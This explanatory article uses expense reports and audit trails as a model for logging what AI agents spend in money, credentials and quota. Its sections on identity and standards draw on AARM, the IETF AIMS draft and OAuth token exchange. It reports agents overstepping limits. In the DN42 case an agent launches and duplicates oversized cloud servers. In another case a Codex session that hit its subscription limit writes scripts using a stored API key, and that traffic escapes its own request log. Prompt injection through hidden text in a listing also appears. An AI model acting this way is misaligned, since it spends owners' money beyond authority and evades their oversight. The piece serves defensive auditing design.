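# Expense reports and audit trails as a model for recording what AI agents spend

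## What an expense report does, and what an AI agent spends

An expense report itemises what an employee has spent on the employer's business. The employee hands it in with receipts, and the employer checks it, pays the money back and enters the cost in the books. The papers behind each line, from the hotel bill to the ledger entry, form an audit trail, which lets somebody who was not there work out later where the money went. Employers depend on this because they cannot watch every purchase.

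AI agents put their owners in a similar position. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, online services or other agents, and many of those steps use something that belongs to someone else. An agent might book a flight with a company card, log in to a customer database with a company key, or use up a day's allowance of an online service. Afterwards, the owner wants to know what the agent spent and why. The expense report is an obvious model, but some parts of it hardly carry over to agents, so it helps to look first at how expense reports work.

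### One hotel bill

Suppose an engineer spends two nights in Denver visiting a client. She pays the hotel $430 on her own credit card, and the hotel gives her a receipt. She bears the cost until the firm reimburses her. She adds a line to her expense report with the amount, the dates, the hotel and the reason for the trip, and her manager, who knows whether the firm has a client in Denver, approves it. A clerk in accounts checks the line against the receipt, pays her the $430 and records the cost under travel. Months later, an auditor may select that line from a few thousand and trace it from the ledger back to the hotel's bill.

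Cheating is hard here because different people have different parts of the information. The engineer could invent a client, but the hotel writes the bill. Hotel staff know the price and dates but not why she came, and the manager knows about the client but never saw the room. To claim $600 for that room, she would need a forged bill or a second person willing to lie.

US tax practice builds on the same split, using two records: the employee's own expense account, and documentary evidence such as receipts or paid bills (Federal Register, 1997). Under *Publication 463*, the guide to travel and similar expenses from the US tax agency, the IRS, a hotel receipt is enough if it shows the hotel's name and location, the dates of the stay, and separate amounts for charges such as lodging, meals and telephone calls. A cancelled cheque is not enough on its own, because it proves a payment but not a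 business reason. The employee normally has to give the reason in writing, but the IRS waives this requirement when the reason is clear from the circumstances, as with a sales representative who drives an established route of customers.

### The accountable plan

Tax law gives American employers a strong motive to run this cycle properly. If a company's arrangement counts as an "accountable plan", the money it pays back to staff is not income, and nobody owes payroll tax on it. If the arrangement fails the test, the same money is wages. The test is in eCFR's *§ 1.62-2 Reimbursements and other expense allowance arrangements* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), and it has three conditions:

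1. The expense has a business connection: the employee incurred a deductible cost while working for the employer.
2. The employee substantiates the expense to the employer within a reasonable time.
3. The employee returns any money beyond the substantiated amount, also within a reasonable time.

In the regulation's example of the first condition, a firm pays its engineers $200 a day whether they travel or not, and on travelling days it relabels $50 of that as travel money. All $200 is wages, because the firm would have paid it anyway. When an employee breaks the third condition by keeping an excess under an otherwise sound plan, only the excess becomes wages, and colleagues under the same plan are unaffected.

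To substantiate a travel expense, an employee must give the employer its amount, time, place and business purpose. For expenses not covered by the special rules on travel and similar expenses, the regulation also prohibits combining costs under a broad heading such as "travel" or a vague one such as "miscellaneous business expenses". The IRS lets an employee make one daily entry for taxi fares or telephone calls. It requires receipts only for lodging and for other expenses of $75 or more, with an exception for transport where no receipt is readily available. According to the Federal Register, the IRS announced in 1995 that the threshold would rise from $25 to $75, and it is still $75 for 2025.

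A reasonable time depends on the circumstances, but the eCFR text sets fixed limits that count as reasonable. The employer may pay an advance within 30 days of the expense. The employee then has 60 days after the expense to substantiate it and 120 days after the expense to return any excess. Alternatively, the employer can send statements at least quarterly and allow 120 days from each. A company that routinely overpays staff and skips the tax on the excess loses both options.

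The IRS gives more weight to a record made at the time of an expense than to one made later from memory, though a weekly log is acceptable. An employee without full records can offer his or her own statement plus supporting evidence. That evidence must be direct or documentary for a cost or a date, but circumstantial evidence can be enough for a purpose. If the nature of the situation made a receipt impossible, the IRS accepts the best proof the employee could get. It also allows sampling in some cases. For example, a driver who logs the first week of every month, and can show that those weeks are typical, may use them to prove the business use of a car for the whole year. Taxpayers generally keep the records behind a deduction for three years after filing.

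These rules suit a slow spender. A sixty-day deadline is comfortable for someone who makes a few purchases a week, and a $75 receipt threshold does little harm when a person can buy only so many cheap things in a day. But a program could spend $5,000 in an afternoon by making a thousand $5 purchases, and a rule copied from the IRS would not require a receipt for any of them.

### Reimbursement, company card and advance

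In the Denver case, the engineer spends $430 of her own money on her employer's behalf, so the employer can refuse to reimburse her until it sees the receipt.

With a company card, the employer pays at the moment of purchase and has to get the explanation afterwards. The IRS notes that an employee who charges costs to the employer's card owes the same records as one who claims them back, and must repay any amount they cannot account for. Because the employer has no reimbursement to withhold, card issuers have found another way to enforce record-keeping. Mercury, a US company that offers banking services to businesses, freezes an employee's card when a receipt, memo or category is missing and unfreezes it when the employee supplies the item, as Bacudo reported in *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards* (2026).

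With a cash advance, the employer pays even earlier. Under the eCFR rules, the advance must be a reasonable estimate that does not exceed the expected costs, the employer must pay it close to the date of spending, and the employee must return the remainder. In an IRS example, an employee receives $450 for five days of meals and incidentals in Phoenix, at $90 a day, but comes home after three days and owes the employer $180 for the other two.

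An AI agent has no savings or credit card of its own, so there is nothing to reimburse. Nor does it need its own money. The belief that agents do is the first mistake about them listed in *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS. The company card is the closer model when an agent draws on a company account up to a limit, and the advance is closer when somebody has loaded a balance beforehand. According to FF News, the crypto payments firm MoonPay has announced a card of the second type, a virtual Mastercard that lets people and agents spend stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) they already hold. Either way, the money is gone before anyone reads a report, and a refusal to reimburse would cost the agent nothing, though it would worry the engineer.

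### Who stands behind the agent

The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose resources it spends. The operator is whoever runs the agent's software. A retailer that runs a stock-ordering agent on its own machines is both principal and operator, but a retailer that rents the agent from a software company is only the principal.

The language model inside an agent produces text, some of which amounts to a request to use a tool. The harness is the software between the agent and the world that carries out the request, returns the result to the model and usually writes the log. The engineer in Denver had no equivalent. Hers would have been a personal assistant who placed all her calls, paid all her bills and kept her diary. Even an excellent diary would still have been a record made by her own side.

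When an agent spends money, at least, a contract settles who is responsible. Mercury's customer help page, *Agent cards*, states that a company is responsible for what its agent buys, just as it would be for an employee's purchases on a corporate card. Mercury does not vet the agent. The customer chooses and runs it, and keeps the usual right to dispute a charge.

### Money, credentials and quota

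Money is the easiest of an agent's resources to track, because each payment moves from one account to another and the recipient has their own reasons to record it.

A credential is a key, token or card number that lets its holder act with someone's authority. A key to the customer database works as well after a thousand logins as it did before the first, and so does any copy of it. Because using a credential doesn't lower a balance, a month-end check of balances will miss any misuse that did not also cost money. Mercury acknowledges that once an agent has fetched a card's number, expiry date and security code, those details are held wherever the agent runs, including on the AI platform that powers it. Mercury keeps certain records of the requests to reveal the details and sees the purchases on the card, but it cannot see who else has a copy.

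Quota is the amount of a service that an account may use in a given period, such as requests per minute or tokens per day (tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI services measure use). If an agent uses up a minute's worth of requests at ten o'clock, every other program on the account has to wait, but by a minute past ten the quota has renewed and no sign of the shortage remains. Similarly, an employee who takes the office pool car files no expense claim, even if a colleague needed the car that morning.

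A single call to a paid online service can involve all three, because the agent presents a key, uses up part of a rate limit and adds a fraction of a cent to a bill. An expense report records only the money. Finance software has begun to cover a little more. In July 2026, Ramp, an expense-management company, launched a tool that tracks what firms spend on AI subscriptions and API usage (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* treats this spending as a separate problem from the purchases agents make.

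### Cards for agents

Companies were giving agents cards before anyone sold cards designed for them. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, told Fast Company that customers had been manually issuing the firm's ordinary virtual cards to agents, PYMNTS reported. In August 2026 Mercury (2026) announced dedicated agent cards, along with budgets, receipt collection and accounting for human staff. Two weeks earlier, the payments company Corpay had launched its own card, which lets approved agents create virtual cards themselves, according to Bacudo's *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (2026). Mercury requires a person to create the cards. In November, PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) listed Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate as firms providing cards for agents. Finance chiefs are more cautious than the vendors. In the survey that article cites, 52%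 would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, but fewer than a third would let it reallocate budgets.

Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* likens the product to a company card whose preset rules act automatically, in place of a person who reads expense reports after the fact. This does away with the report, but a card limit controls only how much an agent can spend, not whether the company wanted the purchase. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay under its limit while exceeding its authority. The transaction details that Mercury names are amount, merchant and date, which come close to three of the four facts the IRS wants for a trip. The fourth, the business purpose, is missing from the card record and usually has to come from the agent's own log.

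There is not much evidence yet on how well any of this works. PYMNTS cites Ramp's finding that out-of-policy spending fell by 62% over two years at companies that used agents for expense management, but those agents checked employees' purchases, so the figure has little bearing on agents that do the buying. Oobit, another card vendor, argues in *Software is the new employee now it has a corporate card* that expense platforms are built to assign each charge to a person and approval systems are built for someone waiting to click, while an agent may make thousands of decisions an hour. Oobit has an interest in selling its card, but its argument fits the Denver example, where every step involved a person.

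AI safety researchers also want audit trails, for reasons that go well beyond money. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that lists auditability among ten principles for managing their risks. Auditability there means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during the run and after it. The report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected, which is far more detail than an expense report requires. It also recommends that companies deploying agents protect those logs against tampering. Most of these logs are still the agent's own account of its work, so independent evidence, like a hotel's bill in an expense report, has to come from an outside party.

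Most parts of the expense system have a counterpart for agents, and nearly every pairing has a weak point.

| Part of the expense system | Counterpart for an AI agent | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who spends | Agent, acting through its harness | Which agent acted, and for which principal |
| Line in the expense report | Entry for a payment, a use of a credential or a draw on quota | Whether the purpose on record is the real one |
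| Manager's approval | Permission from a system the agent does not control | Whether a person can keep up |
| Company card or cash advance | Agent card or preloaded balance | A limit covers the amount, not the choice of purchase |
| Travel budget | Hard cap that refuses further spending | Whether the cap acts before the money goes |
| Seller's receipt | Record from whoever received the payment or the call | Some services write none |
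| Clerk's check of claim against receipt | Comparison of the agent's log with an outside record | Whether an outside record exists, and what both lack |
| Auditor's sample | Later review of selected entries | Too many entries, too little time |
| Refused reimbursement | Frozen card or narrower permissions | The agent has no money to lose |

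## What one entry should record for money, credentials and quota

A property firm gives an agent $200 and asks it to compare rents in three cities. The agent buys a dataset of past rents for $120, then calls a language model 4,000 times, once for each apartment on the market, at $0.01 a call, for another $40. It also uses a credential for the firm's cloud storage 310 times, and its model calls use 40% of the data team's hourly quota with the model provider. An ordinary expense report would show $160 spent and $40 left, but it would not show the credential use or the quota use.

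### The fields

The dataset looks most like a normal expense. Its entry needs the amount, time, payee and purpose, like the engineer's line for her Denver hotel. It also needs details that an employee could give the accounts clerk if asked.

Each entry should record the task, so that the $120 and the $40 end up under the same job. It should also name the agent and its principal, which is harder than it sounds, and give the action with its exact arguments. Six months later, a reviewer can see from "ordered the 2026 rent file, single-user licence, automatic renewal off" what the firm owns and whether another charge is coming, while "bought data" is useless. Quantity and unit price belong in separate fields, because a bill can double when the price doubles or when the agent buys twice as much, and the remedies are different.

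The entry should point to the approval instead of describing it, because the word "approved" in the agent's own log proves very little. The pointer leads to a grant, a permission that a system outside the agent's control issued and recorded.

The outcome field must allow for an unknown result. Suppose the data seller's website stops responding just after the agent submits the order. The agent may or may not have bought the file, and if it tries again it may buy it twice. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a set of design patterns for agent software, has the audit code write an entry before each action, another after it, and another if it fails. A crash during the order then leaves an opening entry with no result, and somebody can ask the seller what happened.

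Finally, the entry needs an identifier that also appears in other people's records, ideally the seller's order number. A number that exists only in the agent's harness can link the agent's own entries, but it can't be used to find the sale in the seller's books.

### Four existing formats

No common format covers all of this. The closest to an agent's expense line is *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that intercepts an agent's actions, decides whether to allow them and records the result. It requires a signed record of every action, containing the tool, operation, parameters and time; the session and its history so far; the identities involved and their privileges; the decision and the policy behind it; any approval or deferral; and the result. Errico calls this record a receipt, but the side deploying the agent writes it, so it is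 a signed agent log and not the equivalent of a hotel's bill.

AARM also requires entries for refused actions. Expense reports have no equivalent, since employees don't file claims for purchases their manager vetoed, but it would be useful to know that an agent had tried forty times to buy something and been refused. However, AARM's required fields don't include price, amount or quota, so the $120 would appear only if it was among the order's parameters.

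The web edition of version 1.0, Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (AARM, 2026), sets a shorter minimum. Each record must include the original action, the decision, the time and the policy context, and a separate rule ties each record to an agent's identity. Two products could therefore both cite AARM and keep rather different records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* now develops the specification, and a second version is planned.

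The AIMS draft began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has since adopted it under a new name. The July text (IETF, 2026) requires each audit event to record the agent, the user or system it acts for, the resource or tool, the requested action and the decision on it, the time, and an identifier for correlating records. It also requires a record of any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and of any later withdrawal of access and its cause. These fields give a good record of who was allowed to do what, but there is no field for cost, and the minimum list omits the result of the action.

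OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the traces that programs emit while they run. The 2025 editions of its conventions for generative AI cover the model, the operation, and the number of input and output tokens, but not the price. FOCUS, the FinOps Foundation's common format for technology bills, has columns for quantity, unit, unit price and billed cost in version 1.2, from 2025. The service provider fills in these columns, and a single row may combine thousands of calls made over an hour or a day. The row doesn't show why the customer made those calls unless the customer attached a label beforehand.

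| Field | AARM | AIMS draft | OpenTelemetry | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time of action | Time of event | Start and end of each step | Start and end of charge period |
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters | Tool or resource, requested action | Operation, model, tool; arguments optional | Service and resource |
| Quantity | No | No | Tokens in and out | Yes, with unit |
| Price and amount | No | No | No | Yes |
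| Purpose | User's original request, where available | No | No | Only through customer's labels |
| Approval | Approver, decision, time | Decision | No | No |
| Outcome | Result or error | Not in minimum list | Finish reason or error | The charge itself |
| Shared identifier | Session | Transaction or request | Trace | Invoice and resource |

A firm could get most of what an entry should record by joining an AARM record to a FOCUS row. But the AARM record has a session number and the bill has an invoice number, so unless somebody arranged in advance for one identifier to appear in both, the firm has to guess which ones match from times and amounts. That is easy enough for one dataset purchase but hopeless for 4,000 nearly identical calls.

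### The price of a model call

Model providers charge by the token, at different rates for different classes of token. New input is the text the model has not recently processed. Cached input is text the provider has kept from an earlier call and can process again cheaply. Output is what the model writes, generally including any reasoning it produces before its answer. Some tools that the provider runs, such as web search, carry a charge for each use. So:

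> cost of a call = sum over token classes (tokens × price per token) + sum over tools (uses × price per use)

In the rent example, suppose made-up prices of $2 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In one call, the agent sends 2,000 new tokens ($0.004) and 5,000 cached ones ($0.001), and the model writes 500 ($0.005). With no tool charges, the call costs $0.01.

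Before the call, the harness can count the input, but it cannot determine how much the model will write, whether the provider still has the cached text, or how many searches the model will run. It can still calculate a maximum cost. If the request limits output to 4,000 tokens and nothing is in the cache, the call could cost $0.054, more than five times the actual price. Over 4,000 calls, the maximum is $216, which is more than the agent's whole budget, while the actual cost is $40.

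For this reason Yu checks the remaining token budget before each call and records usage after it. The entry should keep both figures and label the first as an estimate. It should also store the prices in effect at the time, because a reviewer who applies today's prices to last spring's tokens will get the wrong cost. Providers differ on whether their input count includes cached tokens, and a program that assumes wrongly will count them twice or miss them.

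### Credentials: a key register

An expense line for the 310 uses of the storage credential would show $0.00. A better model is a key register, where a caretaker writes down who took which key, which doors it opens, and when it went out and came back.

For a digital credential, the entry should record which one the agent used, its scope (what it permits), how long it lasts, and what the agent actually reached with it. Scope is easy to confuse with what the agent reached. The agent in the example may have a credential that opens every folder the firm owns, yet open only the one for rents. Its 310 uses would look harmless, but the other folders would still be exposed for as long as the credential worked.

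The difference between what a credential permits and what an agent uses can be expensive. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a three-person agency that built a chatbot on Bedrock, Amazon's service for access to AI models. The chatbot was meant to use Haiku, a small model, for an expected bill of under $100. But its access keys permitted every model on the service, and attackers who took them from a server ran up $14,000 in one day. A log of the chatbot's own calls would have shown only cheap ones, but an entry recording the keys' scope would have shown the excess access before anybody stole them.

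An agent can keep a copy of a credential, so the register should record when the credential expired or was revoked, rather than when the agent returned it. AARM recommends but does not require issuing credentials just in time, keeping them valid as briefly as possible, limiting each to one kind of operation, and logging their use. Errico proposes testing that limit by requesting a credential for reading and checking that it cannot write.

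The register must not contain credentials, because anyone who can read it could then use them. The IETF draft repeats existing security advice to log a token's identifier or a hash of it (a short fingerprint computed from the token) instead of the full token. It describes an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction, perhaps for a larger amount. To address this, it recommends transaction tokens, which are short-lived, apply to one transaction with fixed details, and carry a unique transaction number. That number could also serve as the shared identifier in the spending record, at least within the systems that handle the token.

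The same caution applies to the exact arguments of an action, which may include a password or a tenant's name and income. These should not end up in a spending log. A firm can replace the sensitive values with hashes and keep the originals somewhere with tighter access, though this makes them less convenient for a reviewer to read.

### Quota: who had to wait

Suppose the provider allows the data team 10,000 model calls an hour. The rent agent makes its 4,000 calls between ten and eleven. In the same hour, a program that reads invoices for the team needs 6,500 calls. It gets 6,000, so the last 500 invoices wait until eleven.

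The invoices are delayed even if the team pays a flat monthly fee and the agent's calls add nothing to the bill. The entry should therefore record not just "40%" but how much the agent used, out of what allowance, over what period, and which other work it delayed. At 7,500 tokens each, the 4,000 calls also used 30 million tokens, so if the account has a daily token limit too, the agent might reach that limit first.

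The agent's harness can count its own calls but not the invoice program's, so the figure for the delay has to come from the provider's account-wide figures, or from a gateway through which all the team's programs send their calls. Even with that figure, assigning blame takes judgement. All 6,500 invoice calls would have gone through without the rent agent, and they also would have if the invoice program had started at eleven. The entry can record that 500 calls waited and leave the team to decide whose work should have gone first.

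### Commitments: five servers for a hobby network

When the agent buys the dataset, the firm owes nothing more after it pays. A commitment, such as a subscription or a running server, is an obligation the agent creates now that costs money later. An entry that records only the payment misses most of that cost.

In May 2026 an agent with access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account set out to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The fullest account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian (2026), a network engineer who wrote from the network's side. The operator's remarks come from chat logs that Lan Tian published with some editing. On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, explaining that its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

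The agent decided it needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, plus load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole setup. According to InfoQ, the operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the scan.

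There was no payment to record when the agent launched the servers. The charges built up while they ran, averaging about $272 an hour over 24 hours. AWS's cost data can lag by up to a day, so an entry written only once the amount was known would have come too late to matter. But AWS's activity log records a server launch within minutes, which is enough to write a commitment entry: five servers of this type, at this hourly rate, started at this time, with no end date, which can be stopped by deleting this template's resources. When the agent ran the template again, a second entry would have followed.

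An entry should have a separate field for the date a commitment ends. Servers started with a key keep running after the key expires, until someone stops them, so a key that expires within a week may reassure the operator without limiting how long the servers run. Each commitment therefore needs a closing entry when it ends, and a commitment without one is probably still costing money.

### One entry per call, per task or per session

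For a human reader, the 4,000 model calls should go on one line, like a day's taxi fares, because no manager will read 4,000 lines of one cent each.

An average can hide unusual calls. The $40 could be 4,000 calls at one cent each, or 3,900 at half a cent and 100 at 20.5 cents, and in the second case something odd happened a hundred times. Similarly, a summary of the DN42 agent's work by session might have read "deployed scanning servers", which was true but would not have shown that the agent did so more than once.

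Recording every call has drawbacks. Errico suggests testing AARM systems on sessions of 10 to 1,000 actions. The rent job involved 4,000 model calls, 310 storage operations and one purchase, which is over four times the top of that range. He also notes that signing each record adds overhead and that busy systems may have to sign in batches. But storage is cheap, and software can add up detailed entries later but can't recover them from a total.

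It therefore makes sense to record each call but report by task. The report should show the 4,000 calls as one line, with the count, the total, the most expensive call and a link to the detail. A line should combine only items that share the same service, kind of action and task. Every purchase or commitment should have its own line, however small. A session, meaning a stretch of the agent's running time, is a poor unit for a report because it may include work for several tasks, or only part of one.

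### The purpose is only a statement

The stated purpose is the field an agent can fill in most fluently. The DN42 agent wanted five servers so that it could scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". A busy manager might well have accepted that reason, because it is specific and technical and fits the task. But it justified spending thousands of dollars on a job that needed about five dollars.

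An honest agent can still state a misleading purpose. It may have misjudged the task, as in that case, or followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page it read. Errico treats the model, its outputs and the software that directs it as untrusted for this reason. A purpose written by the model shows only what the model wrote at that time. It is still worth recording, preferably before the action, because a reason written afterwards can be fitted to whatever happened.

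The entry should therefore keep the principal's original request next to the agent's purpose, and mark who wrote which. AARM includes a way to compare a request with an action automatically. Software turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and computes

> distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

so that closely related texts score near 0 and unrelated ones higher. Errico gives no universal threshold and advises each deployment to find its own. The measure should be able to flag an agent that is asked about rents and starts buying concert tickets. It seems less likely to catch the DN42 case, because starting servers to scan a network is very close in meaning to a request to scan it. The problem there was the size of the purchase, and for that the quantity and price fields are more useful.

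What happened after the purchase is better evidence of its purpose. If the rent agent bought the dataset to compare rents, the storage service's records should show it opening the file, and the finished comparison should contain figures from it. If nobody opened the file, the stated purpose is in doubt.

### The four entries

Here is the rent job with one entry of each kind. The names, times and reference numbers are invented.

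| Field | Dataset | One model call of 4,000 | Storage credential | Model quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rents-17 | Rents-17 | Rents-17 | Rents-17 |
| Time | 10:02 | 10:21 | Issued 10:00, valid to 12:00 | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Payee or service | Data seller | Model provider | Firm's cloud storage | Model provider, data team's account |
| Action and arguments | Order 2026 rent file, single-user licence, no renewal | Extract rent and size from listing 1,873; output limit 4,000 tokens | Read and write, rents folder only | Model calls |
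| Quantity | 1 | 2,000 new input, 5,000 cached, 500 output tokens | 310 uses: 292 reads, 18 writes | 4,000 of 10,000 calls (40%) |
| Unit price | $120 | $2, $0.20 and $10 per million tokens | None | None |
| Amount | $120.00 | $0.01 (ceiling before call: $0.054) | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Purpose, as the agent stated it | Past rents for comparison | Put listings in one format | Save and reread working files | Process listings |
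| Approval | Grant 301 | Grant 302 | Grant 303 | Grant 302 |
| Outcome | File delivered | Answer received | 41 files reached; expired 12:00 | 500 invoice calls waited until 11:00 |
| Shared identifier | Seller's order number | Provider's request number | Hash of credential | Account and hour |

The quota entry has an amount of zero because it covers the same 4,000 calls as the model-call entries, which already record their $40 cost. Counting that $40 twice would make the job appear to have used its entire budget. The entries total $160, as the agent reported, although a later comparison with outside records will reveal a gap in this log.

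## Working out which agent spent it, and for whom

None of the four entries for the rent job includes the name of the agent that made it. On an expense report, the employee's name at the top applies to every line. But an agent's spending is often recorded under the name of an account that other agents, ordinary programs and staff may also use.

### Where the name gets lost

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. If the rent agent and the firm's invoice program send the same key, the provider's bill shows one customer. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, in which 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard whose tokens can identify both a person and a program. In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues call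 static keys an antipattern for agents, partly because a key conveys no identity.

Service accounts, which are logins for software instead of people, cause the same trouble inside a company. If the rent agent and the nightly backup both log in as "reports", the storage service will record "reports" no matter which one opened a folder.

When an agent works under a person's login, the record shows the person's name instead of the agent's. Suppose an analyst leaves her browser signed in and an agent orders a dataset through it. The seller's records will show that she ordered it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, meaning that the program is "indistinguishable" from the person within the rights it has received.

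In July 2026 a developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a flat subscription. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer's account, describes how one session used up its allowance and then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with a key from a settings file in its working folder. OpenAI's billing export showed 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on that key in one day, for about $453. Codex's request log showed none of these requests, because they came from separate programs that the agent had started.

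The developer could still trace the $453. The session's transcript showed the agent writing the scripts, and the export showed all the traffic on a single key and day. But the scripts had also used a Google key that the developer's live application was using at the same time. Google's spending chart jumped during the incident, but the developer couldn't tell how much of the month's total came from the agent.

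### Four questions

An employee's name on an expense report conveys several facts at once. For an agent, these facts are easier to handle separately: which running agent acted, for which principal, under whose authority, and what caused the decision.

Suppose Ruth, an analyst at the property firm, asked for the rent comparison. The firm is the principal, but the agent relies on Ruth's authority, and she may not be allowed to spend the firm's whole budget. If she may spend only $100 on data, the $120 dataset exceeds her authority, even though the agent is genuine and works for the right firm. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed to the agent.

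| Question | What a log can show | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which running agent acted? | The agent's identifier, if each agent has its own | What other programs did after the agent started them |
| For which principal? | The person or company on whose behalf the agent presented itself | Which customer, if an operator's agent serves several through one account |
| Under whose authority? | Who delegated the task, and with what limits | Whether that person had the authority to give |
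| What caused the decision? | The text the model had received by then | Which part of that text made the difference |

Somebody has to look outside the agent's log to find out whether Ruth had the authority. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that, before a transaction goes through, looks up the agent's authority in the same versioned company record that governs human staff. In Ruth's case, the lookup would find the $100 limit, so a valid permission with her name on it would not be enough.

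### From Ruth to a sub-agent

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. An authorization server issues the program a token, which is a set of statements called "claims", usually signed, that a service can check. (These are different from the tokens of text that model providers charge for.) Under RFC 8693, a program can exchange one token for another, and the new one can list everyone involved so far.

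In the rent job, this could work as follows:

1. Ruth signs in, and the authorization server issues a token with her as its subject.
2. The rent agent sends the server two tokens, Ruth's and its own. The server returns a new token that still has Ruth as its subject but names the rent agent as the actor.
3. The rent agent passes that token to a sub-agent that specialises in buying things. The buying agent sends it to the server with its own token, and receives one that names the buying agent as the current actor and the rent agent as an earlier one.
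4. The buying agent presents the last token to the data seller, who can record all three names with the order.

The claim names below come from the standard, and the values are invented.

| Claim | Ruth's token | Rent agent's token | Buying agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub`: on whose behalf | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| `act`: who is acting | None | Rent agent | Buying agent, with the rent agent nested inside |
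| `aud`: where the token is valid | Authorization server | Buying agent | Data seller |
| `scope`: what it permits | Storage, model calls, orders | Orders for data | Order for one rent file |
| `exp`: when it expires | 18:00 | 11:00 | 10:10 |

The second step is easy to get wrong because the actor's token is optional in an exchange. If the rent agent sends only Ruth's token, the result is impersonation. The new token names only her, and the seller can't tell that an agent was involved. Scope doesn't narrow automatically from left to right either, because that depends on what each agent requests and what the server allows.

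If the seller uses a different authorization server from the firm's, the AIMS draft adds another exchange. The agent exchanges its token for a grant that the seller's server will accept, then uses the grant to get a token from that server.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the user a more direct role. It proposes an ID token for the user, another for the agent, and a delegation token that the user signs. The agent's ID token can describe the agent and what it cannot do. The delegation token refers to the other two, sets an expiry time or a means of revocation, and can state the limits of the task. It can also include an address for logging or audit, so that a seller can record what the agent did. A service that trusts the identity provider can then check that Ruth delegated this job to this agent.

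South and colleagues acknowledge some drawbacks. Ruth may have to sign in separately to each service the agent uses, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The identity provider also sees which services the agent deals with, and could build a detailed profile of its activity.

### Gaps in the chain

A spending record needs the whole chain of actors, but under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating the chain across several exchanges. They propose six profiles, some of which disclose the full chain and others only part of it or just the current actor.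 Partial disclosure may suit a firm that doesn't want a seller to know its internal arrangements, but it makes the seller's record less useful for tracing the order.

The chain in a token may not show whether each actor is a person, an ordinary service or an AI agent. According to McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors. Some software has its own way, such as the product described in *Delegation & Agent Chains*, which puts an extra field beside each name to mark it as an agent.

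Withdrawing permission does not necessarily stop the chain either. Under RFC 8693, a token exchange is a one-time event, and whether revoking a token also cancels the tokens issued from it depends on the implementation. If Ruth withdraws her permission at 10:05, the buying agent's token may still work until 10:10. Unless the log includes the withdrawal, as the AIMS draft requires, an order placed at 10:07 will look properly authorised.

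A bigger gap is that a program can skip the exchange. The Codex session's scripts used a key they read from a file, so there was no chain to inspect. The AIMS draft prohibits giving the language model access to the agent's credentials or to those its tools need. The rule is meant to stop the model from using or disclosing them, for instance after it reads text an attacker planted. It would also help with attribution, but only if it covers credentials the model can reach by writing and running a script.

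Firms also have to decide what counts as one agent. AIMS requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity lasts, and credentials that tie the agent to it cryptographically. The access token then identifies the agent in its `client_id` claim and the user or system it acts for in `sub`. But if all ten of the developer's sessions had shared the identifier "codex", even a complete log would not have shown which one wrote the scripts. There can be far more than ten sessions to tell apart. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a bug report in which Codex created 248 over two days. For platforms that host many agents per customer, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes identifiers that the platform never reassigns, like a staff number that a company retires when somebody leaves.

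### What caused the decision

The agent might have ordered the dataset because Ruth's instructions called for it, because of a software error, or because an attacker had planted a request on a web page. The order looks the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, a reviewer needs the text the model received before it acted, including web pages and tool results.

Suppose that text includes a rental listing with hidden words telling the agent to buy the file. Those words may have caused the purchase, but no log can show whether the agent would have bought the file without them. The reviewer can test this by rerunning the job with and without the hidden words. Models can respond differently to the same input, so a single rerun proves little. But if the agent buys the file in nine runs out of ten with the words and one out of ten without them, the words probably influenced the purchase.

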